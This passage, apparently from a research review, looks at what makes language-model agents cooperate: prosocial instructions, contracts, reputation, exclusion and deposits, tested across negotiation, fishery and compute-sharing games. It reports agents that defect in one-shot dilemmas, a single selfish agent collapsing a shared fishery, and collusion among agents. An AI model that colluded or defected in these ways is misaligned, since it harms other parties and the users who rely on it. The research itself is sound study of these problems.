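Huang and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 60 points between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts. In the middle row, models given no instruction about motives did badly without a contract, but a contract raised their score by almost 80 points even when nothing enforced it. For these models in this game, the contract produced most of the improvement, and prosocial instructions added the last 11 to 13 points. Prosocial agents also had an easy task, because they only had to find the outcome with the highest joint payoff.

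The fishing experiments favour dispositions more clearly. Prosocial instructions increased the total gain by about 120 and kept the fishery going for four more months on average. Unenforced written contracts added about 30, and contracts enforced by code did not increase the gain, partly because of the overcautious limits. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make the system collapse. They suggest that agents check one another's code before cooperating, which would itself be an institution.

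Another difficulty is that prosocial prompts help only when providers and users choose to use them, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes. A shopper may not want her agent to care as much about the seller's profit as about her money. The same article reports that recent models, with or without reasoning, consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas from *CoopEval* (2026). This benchmark compares four ways to sustain cooperation, including reputation, mediators and contracts. The agents draft the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to adopt.

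Agents that try to help the whole group can also get worse results if they don't coordinate. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power. When agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini had to maximise everyone's welfare instead of their own payoff, efficiency fell from 99.7% to 82.5%. Some agents asked for enough to meet the whole group's needs, and their requests crowded one another out. Abdullah X noticed this in one model, and only after the planned analysis, so it needs a proper test.

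The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, since Huang co-wrote both the paper that calls for institutional design and the one that says mechanism design is not enough. Chen's results are also consistent with combining the two views, because a rule that protected one model's agents was the most dangerous rule for other models' agents. A designer who can choose both the rules and the agents should test them together, while a marketplace that admits strangers' agents can control only its rules.

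### Which assumptions have been tested

Researchers have tested agents' motives most directly, because a one-sentence instruction can change them. But an instruction to be selfish or prosocial is a rough substitute for a disposition that comes from training, and an agent's owner can remove the instruction just as easily.

There is also some evidence about independence. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and others in which collusion among language-model agents fell when there were more agents and their algorithms were more varied. So far there are only arguments about whether copies would break a leniency programme or whether agents can overwhelm a court.

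The evidence on the effect of having something to lose is indirect. Fines changed how the firms in the Cournot market behaved, but they were only numbers in a prompt, and no owner lost money.

Exclusion seems to work when agents keep the same names. Ng and Shen cite an experiment by Fu and others in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 once agents could cut their links to defectors. Strong theory supports the problem of cheap names, but there is little evidence from AI agents. In Ye and Steinhardt's tests of reporting systems, for example, agents that the platform removed could not return. A researcher could study the problem in a simulated market by letting agents buy new names and varying the deposit while keeping the model fixed. With the payoffs and the court described above, cheating should stop being profitable at a deposit of $12.50. If agents still cheated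 when the deposit was well above that amount, larger deposits alone might not deter them.
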